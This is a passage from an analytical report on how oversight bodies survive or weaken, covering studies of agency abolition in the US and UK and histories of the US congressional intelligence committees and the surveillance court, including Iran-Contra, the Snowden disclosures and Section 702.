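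In their model, an agency can hurt politicians by bungling its work or by defying their wishes. Politicians know how often the average agency does either, but they can learn a new agency's rate only from occasional events, such as a scandal reported in the newspapers. Abolishing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they don't act on the first piece of bad news.

The model gives politicians a running score for each agency:

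*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − *λt*

Here *Z*(*t*) is the total damage the agency has done by age *t*, and *λ* is the damage an average agency does in a year. The score therefore measures how much more damage the agency has done so far than an average agency would have. Politicians should abolish the agency when the score first passes a threshold equal to the cost of abolition plus an allowance for what they might learn by waiting.

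Suppose an average agency does one unit of damage a year and the threshold for abolition is five. An agency with a three-unit scandal in each of its first three years scores two, then four, then six, and politicians abolish it in the third year. Another agency that has one such scandal in its first year and none for the next nine has a score of minus seven at age ten. A second scandal the following year would still leave it far below the threshold. A good record can therefore protect an older agency from a scandal that could have contributed to its abolition in its early years.

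This makes the risk of abolition rise and then fall. Almost no agency does enough damage in its first months to be worth abolishing. The worst agencies are then abolished as the damage they do becomes clear, and the survivors mostly have good records.

Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on a version of the same American data, without temporary agencies. By 1997 the government had abolished 227 of the remaining 398, or 57%. The risk of abolition did rise and then fall with age, but the age at which it peaked is uncertain. The article's abstract gives five years and its conclusion gives twelve, and in one of its models a peak in the second year can't be distinguished from one in the fifth. Research on a different set of 142 independent American agencies also suggests that young agencies are at greater risk. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*,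 Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that pressures from an agency's surroundings mattered most in its "adolescence", and that changing its core goals made an agency no more or less likely to survive.

The learning model also correctly predicted that agencies would be less likely to be abolished when the government had a large deficit. Closing an agency costs money at first and its programmes usually continue elsewhere, although politicians often justify abolition as a way to save money.

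None of this proves that learning causes the pattern. Carpenter and Lewis didn't check whether abolitions tend to follow scandals, and they accept that a mixture of the older theories could produce a similar curve. If the model is right, it is also worrying for overseers, because politicians abolish agencies that cause them trouble, and a good overseer may cause more trouble than a bad one.

### Ministers and agencies in Britain

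A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually abolish a public body more easily than an American president can, so a change of government might endanger such bodies even more in Britain. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) covers the survival of British executive agencies, which deliver services for government departments, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, apparently to make their own mark. Heavy media attention to an agency strengthened this tendency.

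Agencies that missed their official targets were no more likely to be abolished than those that met them, and their replacements performed no better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians gradually identify and remove bad agencies, although a minister may care about failures that the targets don't measure. James and colleagues did find that more financially autonomous agencies, which relied less on money voted by Parliament, were less likely to be abolished.

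Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, reached a different conclusion about party politics. They followed 723 British bodies meant to work at some distance from ministers, such as regulators, expert committees and tribunals, from 1985 to 2008. Over that period, 420 of them ceased to exist. Right-wing governments generally abolished more bodies, except when public debt was very high. But a body was at no greater risk when the government's views were far from those of the government that created it (the estimated effect was almost exactly zero).

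The two British results may both be right. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies because those exist to carry out tasks efficiently rather than to be independent. They also measured the distance between governments' political positions, which can miss cases where a minister scraps the agency of a predecessor from the same party. The UK AI safety institute is a directorate inside a department, so it seems closer to the executive agencies than to the more independent bodies.

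Regulators in the second study faced about half the risk of being abolished that bodies representing consumers and other groups did. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because a government that abolishes a regulator damages its own reputation for keeping promises. They offer several possible reasons why political distance had no effect. For example, parties may hold back because they fear retaliation when their opponents return to power, or the bodies may adjust to each new government just enough to survive. An oversight body that adjusts in this way could give up some of its independence.

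### What counts as a death?

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that only about 15% of the American agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared fifty years later. That is roughly 0.3% a year, compared with almost 4% a year in the later American data.

| Study | Deaths | Approximate hazard per year | What counted as a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 15% of agencies alive in 1923 | 0.3% | The boundary around the organisation disappears |
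| Lewis | 251 of 426 | 3.9% | Full abolition, or a change of name, location and function together |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 420 of 723 | 7.4% | Abolition, merger, replacement or another clear break |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Kaufman counted a death only when an organisation stopped existing as a distinct group, while Kuipers and colleagues suspect that the broader American rule exaggerates mortality. Under the broader rule, agencies can count as terminated even when the government is strengthening their work. For example, the United States closed four smaller narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration to enforce drug laws more vigorously, and all four count as terminated. The renaming of the US AI safety institute would not count, however, because the institute stayed in the same department.

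The samples also differ. Kaufman compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so he missed any agency that was created and closed between those years. He looked only at agencies inside the main government departments, and these agencies may be safer than others. Many of those on the 1923 list had presumably already survived the years when they were most likely to be closed. The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from the samples and how much from the definitions.

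The higher estimates are a better guide to the risk facing a new body because they follow agencies from their creation. But even when American governments abolish an agency, they rarely abandon its function completely. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

Researchers also can't say with much confidence which bodies will survive. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018) reviewed decades of this research in *Explaining the survival of public organizations* and concluded that no single factor or set of factors explains survival. They added competition as another factor. When many agencies exist at once, they have to fight harder for money and political support, and more of them close. Of the 142 independent agencies in their data, 68 still existed at the end of 2011.

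### Alive but weaker

President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970. The American survival data record only that the agency still exists, so they don't show how much it shrank in the early 1980s. By the EPA's own count, its workforce fell by about 17%, from about 13,100 in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983. Most of the fall came under Anne Gorsuch, whom President Reagan appointed to run the agency and who wanted to shrink it. The House of Representatives held her in contempt in 1982 for withholding documents about the clean-up of toxic waste, and she resigned the following year. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, returned to replace her. By 1985 the workforce had recovered to about 12,400, so the loss of staff may not count as lasting weakening.

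The British government set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a decade of scares about salmonella, E. coli and "mad cow" disease had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulation. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government might abolish the agency. It survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling, where the agency had argued against retailers' interests, and for checking that food is what the seller claims. Sellers were later caught passing off horse meat as beef, and both the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. Greasley and Hanretty think the government kept the agency because it still needed the public to trust food safety. The memory of a crisis may therefore do more to keep an agency in existence than to protect its powers.

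Nobody has produced a comparable count of bodies that were hollowed out in this way. Carpenter and Lewis considered including agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, but decided against it. They argued that such cases are rare, that deep cuts often lead to formal abolition anyway, and that the two outcomes would look similar in a model. They gave no figures to show that such cases are rare, and the EPA is a counterexample to the claim about abolition because it survived deep cuts. A proper count would need yearly records of each body's staff, powers and access to information, which are much harder to collect than dates of abolition.

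### Crisis-driven bodies and famous cases

These studies cover government bodies in general, and none compares bodies created in a crisis with others. They also leave out many overseers. Lewis's definition of "agency" excludes Congress and the courts, so the intelligence committees and the surveillance court don't qualify. His data end in 1997, seven years before Congress created the privacy board. He also excluded the inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside American departments and are among the country's most important overseers.

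The general results suggest that being created in a crisis could make a body either more or less likely to survive. A scandal can persuade Congress to create a body by statute, which roughly halved the rate of abolition in the American data. But a scandal also attracts media attention, which made British ministers more likely to abolish their predecessors' agencies. A fair test would compare crisis-driven bodies with others that had similar legal forms and began in the same years.

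Case studies can show how an oversight body changed internally, but well-known cases are a poor guide to how often such bodies weaken. Suppose 20 of 100 oversight bodies weaken badly. Journalists and scholars cover 15 of those 20, because decline makes a good story, but only 8 of the other 80. Then 15 of the 23 well-known bodies, or 65%, would have weakened badly, even though the true rate was 20%.

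Survivorship bias can also make government bodies look more durable than they are. Lewis suggests that people think of early American agencies as long-lived because they remember those that still exist and have forgotten the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board. The same bias affects any study that needs a long record. The intelligence committees, the surveillance court and the privacy board have decades of history partly because nobody abolished them in their first few years.

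## What happened to the US intelligence committees?

Congress's two intelligence committees have changed a great deal since the 1970s in what they know and how hard they press the intelligence agencies. Most studies of government agencies would still count them as complete successes, because those studies measure survival and Congress has never abolished either committee. Their history helps test whether oversight fades because the public loses interest, because legislators gain little from it, or because the overseers lacked important powers from the start.

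### The investigations of 1975 and 1976

Until 1975, subcommittees of the armed services committees were responsible for overseeing the CIA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, which some called "benign neglect". The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 began to change this. It banned the CIA from spending money on a covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) unless the president told Congress why the operation mattered to national security. Congress passed the amendment because it had not known about CIA operations in Chile and Southeast Asia.

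After the press reports of domestic spying, the Senate and House each set up a temporary committee to investigate, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike respectively. Pike's committee fought openly with President Ford over documents, and the House voted not to publish its final report without Ford's approval. Somebody then leaked the report, and the *Village Voice* printed it in February 1976. Johnson (2016) notes in *Congress and the American Experiment in Holding Intelligence Agencies Accountable* that the FBI never identified the leaker. The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability* argues that opponents of reform ran a successful distraction campaign that year.

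Despite the campaign, the Senate voted 72–22 in May 1976 to create a permanent committee, and the House followed in July 1977. Both committees could issue subpoenas and authorise the agencies' programmes each year, although other committees still decided how much money the agencies received. In 1978 President Carter ordered the agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress soon wrote this duty into law. The law required the agencies to report important plans in advance, and to report illegal activities and serious failures. But in urgent cases it let a president start a covert action and tell the committees afterwards, "in a timely fashion".

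### Iran-Contra and the 1991 law

Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House committee, at first protected the agencies from intrusive questions, but by the early 1980s he was sponsoring a ban on spending for the Reagan administration's covert operations in Central America. William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, told Johnson in 1984 that the business of Congress was to stay out of his business, according to The Washington Times (2018).

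Reagan's officials evaded both the ban and the committees. In 1985 and 1986 they secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The House committee had heard that Oliver North, a White House aide, was helping the Contras, and some of its members questioned him in August 1986. North denied it and the committee let the matter drop. Lee Hamilton, then its chairman, later told Johnson that North and North's former boss had lied to him. A senior CIA officer described his own answers to Congress as "technically correct, [if] specifically evasive". Reagan had told the CIA in writing not to inform the committees of the sales to Iran, and they found out only after a Lebanese magazine published the story in November 1986.

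The committees had the legal powers they needed to investigate, but these were of little use while officials were willing to lie and nobody outside could contradict them. Congress reacted strongly once the Iran-Contra affair became public. It held televised hearings in 1987, and in 1989 it gave the CIA an independent inspector general who had to report serious problems to both committees. A 1991 law defined covert action for the first time, required the president to approve each one in writing, and banned approval after the fact.

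Many members also wanted the president to report every covert action within 48 hours. President George H. W. Bush successfully resisted this, as political scientist Glenn Hastedt recounts in a 2013 essay for E-International Relations. The committees came out of the scandal with more legal power, which fits the ratchet theory, but the gap Reagan had used remained.

### Briefings for eight people

The law also lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress, the "Gang of Eight". They are the party leaders in each chamber and each party's senior member on each intelligence committee. After 9/11, President George W. Bush used similarly narrow briefings for a programme that let the National Security Agency (NSA) listen to some Americans' international calls without warrants. He later said he had briefed the eight leaders more than a dozen times.

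A briefing of this kind gives a legislator knowledge but little chance to use it. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to the vice president by hand because he could not let a typist see the letter, and he kept a copy in a safe. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not assess the programme without advice from staff or experts.

The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Two months later, at the height of the controversy, the Republican majority on the Senate committee declined to open a full investigation. The Democrats could do little. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) points out that the minority party can't issue subpoenas by itself. On most subjects it can try to embarrass the government into answering, but in intelligence the embarrassing facts are usually secret. In January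 2007, when the Democrats took control of Congress, the administration agreed to put the programme under the surveillance court.

The change in party control best explains why the government gave way at that moment, although the administration was also facing lawsuits over the programme. Bernstein's life cycle can't easily explain the timing, since the committees were no younger than they had been a year earlier, and falling public attention doesn't explain it either.

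### The study of CIA interrogations

In 2002 the CIA began using waterboarding and other brutal methods on terrorism suspects. It told the leaders of the intelligence committees about the programme later that year, but most members did not learn of it until September 2006, hours before President Bush described it in public.

In March 2009, after the press reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the Senate committee voted 14–1 to investigate the interrogation programme. President Obama had already banned the methods, so the committee was examining a programme that had ended. The Republicans soon withdrew. Democratic staff spent several years reading more than six million pages of CIA records, far more access than anyone in Congress would have expected in 1974.

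The staff had to work in a building provided by the CIA, on a computer network the CIA had set up. There they found an internal CIA review that seemed to support their conclusions. The CIA suspected they had obtained it improperly, and in January 2014 its employees searched the staff's side of the network. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the agency in a Senate speech of interfering with its overseers and possibly violating the Constitution. The CIA's inspector general, a post Congress had strengthened after Iran-Contra, found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. The CIA's director apologised, but a board he had appointed cleared the five in January 2015.

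The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. It concluded that the interrogation methods had been ineffective and that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about them. The CIA and the committee's Republicans rejected much of this. Slick (2018) observes in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* that the committee had split along party lines and could not agree on the facts or the lessons. Even so, in 2015 Congress passed a law that limits all government interrogators to the methods in the army's manual.

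### The disclosures of 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Both committees already knew about it. The Obama administration said Congress had received 35 briefings on the program, including some open to every member.

Committee members who objected couldn't explain why in public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Wyden already knew that it did. The director said it did not, at least not "wittingly", and Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information. The public learned the truth only from Snowden.

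Hastedt thinks the rules turned oversight hearings into mere briefings. Members could read important documents only in certain rooms, had to leave their notes behind, and could not freely discuss what they had read with colleagues or outside experts. Rush Holt, a Democrat who had served on the House committee, complained that the agencies gave precisely correct answers that hid the point. The committees' leaders defended the agencies, replying that few members bothered to attend the briefings.

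The leaders of both committees defended the phone programme after the leak, and in July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against blocking it. Congress ended this form of bulk collection in 2015, after a court ruled against it. The committees' support for the programme could be a sign of capture, but it isn't proof, because many members believed that the records helped to catch terrorists.

### Johnson's shock theory

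Loch Johnson describes this pattern in his "shock theory" of intelligence oversight. Most of the time, he argues, the committees monitor the agencies without much energy. Then a scandal or an intelligence failure shocks Congress into a short, well-publicised investigation. If the shock is bad enough, Congress may also create new laws or institutions, and for a while the committees monitor the agencies intensively to prevent a repeat. Eventually members turn to other priorities and the monitoring lapses, which makes the next shock more likely. Johnson worked for Church's committee in 1975 and for the new House committee from 1977 to 1979 (Johnson 2004, *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies*). He therefore knows the committees unusually well, but he is also assessing a system he helped to design.

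In a later article, Johnson examined ten shocks since the creation of the CIA in 1947 to see what makes Congress react. They range from the surprise of the Korean War and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba to 9/11 and the warrantless wiretaps. He compared the amount of press coverage, chiefly in the *New York Times*, with how energetically officials carried out oversight afterwards, which he rated as low, moderate or high. Heavier coverage tended to go with more vigorous oversight.

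The main problem with this result is probably that a match between coverage and oversight is hard to interpret. A grave scandal may cause both heavy coverage and a serious investigation, even if neither affects the other. Investigations also produce news, so some of the coverage may be a result of oversight. Luck is a smaller concern. If coverage and oversight were unrelated and each had three equally likely levels, about three of ten cases would match, and eight or more would match only about three times in a thousand.

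The choice of cases matters too. Johnson picked the ten shocks he considered most important and acknowledged that others might choose differently. For example, he left out the CIA's interrogation methods but included its link to the Watergate affair, although that link turned out not to be much of a scandal. Because all ten cases are supposed shocks, they can't show how much oversight happens in quiet years. Whether oversight was "vigorous" is also partly a matter of judgement, and Johnson could see the press coverage when he made that judgement.

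With only ten cases, it is also nearly impossible to separate the effect of press coverage from that of party control. During the investigations of 1975 and 1987, Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican. In early 2006, when Republicans held both Congress and the presidency, front-page coverage of the wiretaps did not persuade the Senate committee to investigate. Johnson also concedes that months of front-page stories about Snowden's disclosures produced only a modest response from Congress.

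Larger studies support the general idea that news coverage affects what Congress looks at. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2017) compared news coverage with congressional hearings across many subjects and found that an extra news story had more effect on hearings during a "media storm", a sudden surge of coverage, than at other times. But a hearing prompted by a media storm may not change anything.

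### Few votes in secret work

Amy Zegart doubts that oversight was ever strong enough to weaken much. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, she argues that members of Congress design their committees to help themselves win re-election, and that intelligence work does little to help. Voters rarely think about it, few interest groups care, and the agencies' work is not concentrated in any one place as farming is in Iowa. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that nobody ever gets a bridge built by serving on an intelligence committee. Members who do the job well can't tell voters about it.

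Zegart interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also counted hearings by fifteen committees in five separate years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. These counts are only a rough guide because, as Zegart accepts, they leave out informal contacts and deterrence.

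Her evidence on expertise is stronger. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009–10 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, whereas about a third of a typical armed services committee has served in the military. It was also hard to learn on the job, because both chambers limited how long members could serve on the intelligence committees, officially to stop them from getting too close to the agencies. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that a senator needed about half of the eight-year term to master the basics.

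Inexperience matters more in intelligence than in most subjects because outsiders can't easily supply the missing knowledge. Senator Mike DeWine told a reporter that intelligence officials "answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions." From 1975 to 2008, 15% of the Senate intelligence committee's members served for ten years or more, about half the share on the Armed Services Committee. In the House, the figures were 5% for the intelligence committee and 32% for Armed Services. The term limits explain most of this gap.

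Zegart points out that almost no other committees have such limits, although they too could become friendly with the agencies they oversee. She suspects that members like the limits because the limits let them move quickly to committees that help them more with voters. Her figures also show that the committees became less attractive to powerful members after the 1980s.

| Members who also held top leadership posts in their chamber | 1977–78 | 1987 | 1997 | 2007 |
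|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | 35% | 73% | 47% | 33% |
| House committee | 46% | 47% | 44% | 25% |

The Senate committee's share in 2007 was far below its peak but almost the same as at the start. The peak came just after the Iran-Contra scandal broke, so some senators may have joined because the committee was briefly in the news. That would fit Johnson's theory as well as Zegart's. The House figures show no such peak, only a drop after 1997.

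### Control of the money

Zegart thinks the committees' lack of control over budgets weakens them as much as their lack of expertise does. The intelligence committees can recommend that Congress cancel a programme, but the appropriations committees decide how much the agencies can spend. The appropriations subcommittee on defence handles almost all the intelligence money along with the much larger military budget. In 2010 the Senate's subcommittee had 19 members and seven professional staff to handle a budget of $636 billion. Senator Kit Bond said that it usually got through the intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

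An agency that loses an argument in the intelligence committee can therefore quietly appeal to the appropriators, who have less time and know less about the subject. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to cancel a secret satellite programme. The appropriators overruled it both times. The programme's estimated cost had almost doubled, to $9.5 billion, and its satellites reportedly could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather.

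The committees have had this weakness since the 1970s, so it is better evidence for Moe's view that many agencies are weak by design than for any theory of decline. The main opponents of a stronger committee were other members of Congress who would have lost power to it.

### The 9/11 Commission's verdict

Congress held its own inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the White House restricted its access to intelligence. Families of the victims then lobbied for an independent investigation, and the resulting 9/11 Commission reported in 2004. It called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended either a joint committee of both chambers or two committees with the power to set budgets as well as examine programmes. It also recommended ending term limits so that members could gain experience.

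The Senate made some of the easier changes in October 2004. It abolished term limits on its intelligence committee, created an oversight subcommittee within it, and gave each member a dedicated aide. It also created an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, which never met. Senators voted 73 to 24 to reject a proposal to give the intelligence committee power over budgets. Every member of the Appropriations Committee voted against it except DeWine, who also sat on the intelligence committee.

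In 2007 the House set up a panel of members from both committees, but the panel could only make recommendations, and the House abolished it in 2011. The House's term limits were also still in force when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the reforms in 2018. The Commission had given Congress a "D" for its progress.

Public pressure had forced big changes on the intelligence agencies, but few voters cared how Congress organised its committees. Representative John Murtha said in 2004 that nobody in his district had asked him about it. Grossman and Simon add that the White House had no reason to push for a stronger overseer. Zegart would expect all of this. A simple version of the shock theory explains it less well, since 9/11 was about as large a shock as any overseer could have.

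Opponents of reform had jurisdiction to protect, but they also had serious arguments. If several committees share the work, more members know what the agencies are doing, and one committee may notice what another has missed. A single powerful committee might also grow too close to its subject. Congress had tried such a committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was influential and developed considerable expertise. It ended up both shaping nuclear policy and overseeing the agency that carried it out, and Congress closed it in 1977 partly because of that conflict of interest.

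### Better informed than before 1975

The committees provide much stronger oversight than Congress did before 1975. The agencies now have a legal duty to inform them, and the committees have cleared staff who work on intelligence full-time. Since 2010 the law has also provided for inspectors general at several more agencies, who send the committees their classified reports. Congress also knew much more about secret programmes by the time of the satellite dispute. In the 1960s hardly anyone there would have known enough about such a programme to object to it, but a congressional aide told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programmes in five years and that two of them were dead.

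Slick, a former CIA officer, considers American oversight of intelligence more diverse, redundant and intrusive than any other country's. He also thought the Senate committee was making a promising bipartisan start investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, but that partisan behaviour by the House committee's chairman had kept that committee from playing any serious role. Both committees had similar powers, were led by Republicans, and were dealing with the same scandal under the same president. The difference between them supports Johnson's observation that the character of the people in charge matters a great deal.

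But better access has not always led to more control. The committees knew about the phone records for years and mostly approved. Learning about a secret programme can even make members less free to criticise it, because they can't repeat in public what they have learned only from a classified briefing.

### The committees in 2026

The committees' access to intelligence became less reliable in President Trump's second term. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers after American strikes on Iran in June 2025. It did so again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. In 2025, the office also stopped briefing Congress on threats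 to elections. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and the briefings resumed under Jay Clayton, who took over in August.

These interruptions were too short to count as weakening in themselves. But they happened even though the legal duty to keep the committees informed had not changed, and they came just after the president had used military force, when members most needed information.

The committees' own inactivity lasted longer. *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Republican-led Congress gave the intelligence agencies little scrutiny over two years, even though the administration forced out hundreds of officers and Gabbard cut her own office's staff by about 40%. In June 2026, the senior Democrats on the two committees warned the acting director not to make lasting staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting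 intelligence chief against major workforce changes*), but as members of the minority they had no power to stop the cuts.

The House committee also lost a dispute over its role that autumn. It had wanted to join a private briefing on 1 December with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about how advanced American chips had reached China. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Republicans restricted the briefing to two other committees. Jim Himes, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, blamed its Republican chairman. The decision had partly lost its effect within days, because Huang was by then due to answer the committee's questions in a classified hearing, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee*.

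Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, and Himes is to become chairman in January. He plans to investigate the dismissals, political pressure on analysts, and covert operations abroad. The committee will do this without three of its current members, who lost their seats or otherwise left in the elections, according to *House intelligence and national security hawks suffer major losses* (Bullis, 2026).

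If oversight revives in 2027, party control will be the obvious explanation, as it was in 2007. But the revival won't be a clean test of that explanation, because the public is also paying attention. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters told pollsters the war with Iran was a major factor in their vote. Johnson could reasonably count a war that went badly as another shock.

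## What happened to the US surveillance court?

The surveillance court has stronger formal protection than the intelligence committees. No president can dismiss its judges, they never face voters, and the government needs their permission to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. The court has kept those protections since 1978, but its work has changed. At first it approved wiretaps one at a time. By the late 2000s it was also approving programmes that affected millions of people, and it depended on the agencies to tell it when they broke its rules.

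### Eleven judges and one side

Before 1978, presidents claimed the power to wiretap for national security without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required the government to get a judge's approval first. In an emergency, the government can start at once but must now apply within a week. The Chief Justice chooses the judges from the federal trial courts, without a Senate vote, for a single term of up to seven years. Congress raised the number of judges from seven to eleven after 9/11. They still serve on their home courts and take turns on duty in Washington.

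Critics object to one person choosing all of the court's judges. In 2013, ten of the eleven had been appointed to the federal bench by Republican presidents, and some thought this tilted the court towards the government. But two of the judges who criticised the NSA most severely, Reggie Walton and John Bates, were also Republican appointees.

The court sits in secret, and the judge usually hears only from the government. Hearing from one side is normal for warrants, since a judge who approves the search of a suspected drug dealer's house doesn't hear from the suspect first. But that suspect finds out when the police arrive, and can challenge the warrant at trial. Most of the surveillance court's targets never find out. The government must tell a target if it uses evidence from the surveillance in a prosecution, but judges almost never let the defence read the surveillance application.

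### One application, from draft to order

Walton (2013), writing to Congress as the court's presiding judge, described the procedure. Suppose the FBI suspects an American engineer of passing secrets to a foreign government. Agents gather the facts, and a Justice Department lawyer uses them to write an application. It must show probable cause to believe that the engineer is working for a foreign power and uses the phone or email account the government wants to monitor. It must also set out "minimisation procedures", which limit what the government keeps and shares about Americans.

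The department sends the court a near-final draft of its surveillance request at least seven days before it wants a decision. One of the court's own lawyers checks the draft, often phones the department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis of any weaknesses. The judge may be ready to approve the request, or may want more facts, a hearing or a shorter period of surveillance. The lawyer tells the department, which can then add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes or drop the request.

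If the department goes ahead, a senior official such as the Attorney General signs the final application and the judge rules on it. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again. The judge may add conditions, such as requiring the government to report back. A judge who refuses must give reasons, and the government can appeal to a separate court of three judges, which it first did in 2002.

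### From single warrants to whole programmes

After 9/11, President Bush let the NSA collect data in bulk without asking the court. Justice Department lawyers objected to part of this in 2004, and the administration then sought the court's permission. That July, a judge allowed the NSA to collect bulk records of who was emailing whom, under a provision that investigators normally used to record the numbers dialled from a single phone. Another judge approved the bulk collection of telephone records in May 2006. In January 2007 the court approved a version of the warrantless wiretapping that the *New York Times* had revealed. A different judge read the law more narrowly that spring, so the administration asked Congress to change it.

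Congress passed a temporary law in 2007, then Section 702 in 2008, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the Attorney General and the director of national intelligence jointly authorise the collection for up to a year, and normally need the court's approval before it starts. They send the court a certification, along with their procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' messages. The judge doesn't approve individual targets, but has 30 days to decide whether the certification and procedures satisfy the law and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. If they don't, the government must correct them or stop the collection.

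Section 702 reaches far more people than individual surveillance orders do. The Justice Department (2026) reported that individual orders for electronic surveillance targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Section 702 reaches hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in its report for 2024, listed court orders on only three Section 702 certifications, all of which the judges had modified.

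Only part of this change was mandate drift. Congress deliberately and openly changed the court's purpose when it chose the Section 702 system. The drift came between 2004 and 2007, when individual judges stretched older provisions in secret, so the public could not object. The drift did improve oversight by giving the court a say over programmes the NSA had previously run without a judge. But a judge who approves a set of procedures knows much less about how the government treats any one person than a judge who reads that person's file.

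### How every phone call became "relevant"

The court's approval of bulk telephone records collection depended on the word "relevant" in Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after 9/11. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that the entire collection of call records was relevant, although most people would take the word to cover only the records of a suspect or someone in contact with a suspect. It reasoned that the collection included terrorists' calls, and that analysts could find unknown contacts only by tracing links through a complete history of everyone's calls. So phone companies had to hand over records of their customers' calls every day, including the numbers and times but not the conversations.

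The judge who accepted this argument in 2006 wrote no opinion explaining why. By mid-2013, fourteen judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times. Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full explanation that August, after Edward Snowden's leak, and the court published it in September. She relied on a 1979 Supreme Court decision that the police need no warrant to record the numbers a suspect dials, because the suspect has already shared them with the phone company. She also reasoned that Congress had renewed Section 215 after the government told members how the court interpreted it.

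In May 2015, a federal appeals court rejected the government's reading, as the privacy board had a year earlier. Both reasoned roughly that if a record is relevant merely because it might help to find another record, almost every record would be relevant. The court also refused to assume that Congress had endorsed an interpretation the public knew nothing about.

The appeals court had heard from the American Civil Liberties Union, which was suing the government, but before Snowden the surveillance court had heard from no opponent of the programme. The phone companies could have objected there, but Walton told Congress in July 2013 that nobody who received such an order had ever challenged it. The only company he could name that had contested a surveillance demand on its merits was Yahoo, which lost a case under the temporary 2007 law. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, Congress had given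 the companies a fire alarm, but they had little reason to pull it on behalf of customers who didn't know about the programme.

### Rules the court could not check

The court has no investigators. Its rules require the government to report a breach as soon as it discovers one. Judges can then demand more information or order the agency to delete data or stop the activity. The system works only if someone in the government notices the breach and reports it accurately.

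The telephone orders allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that it had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the standard. The practice had begun in 2006, so the court had been renewing the programme for more than two years based on a false description. Walton, who was handling the case, wrote that the restriction on searches had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA ask the court's permission for almost every search.

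In 2011 the government admitted that its Section 702 collection was picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Judge Bates ruled part of the programme unconstitutional and noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. The NSA tightened its procedures and deleted older data. In 2016 the court learned that NSA analysts had been breaking the new rules by searching some of the messages for information about Americans, and another judge accused the agency of an institutional "lack of candor".

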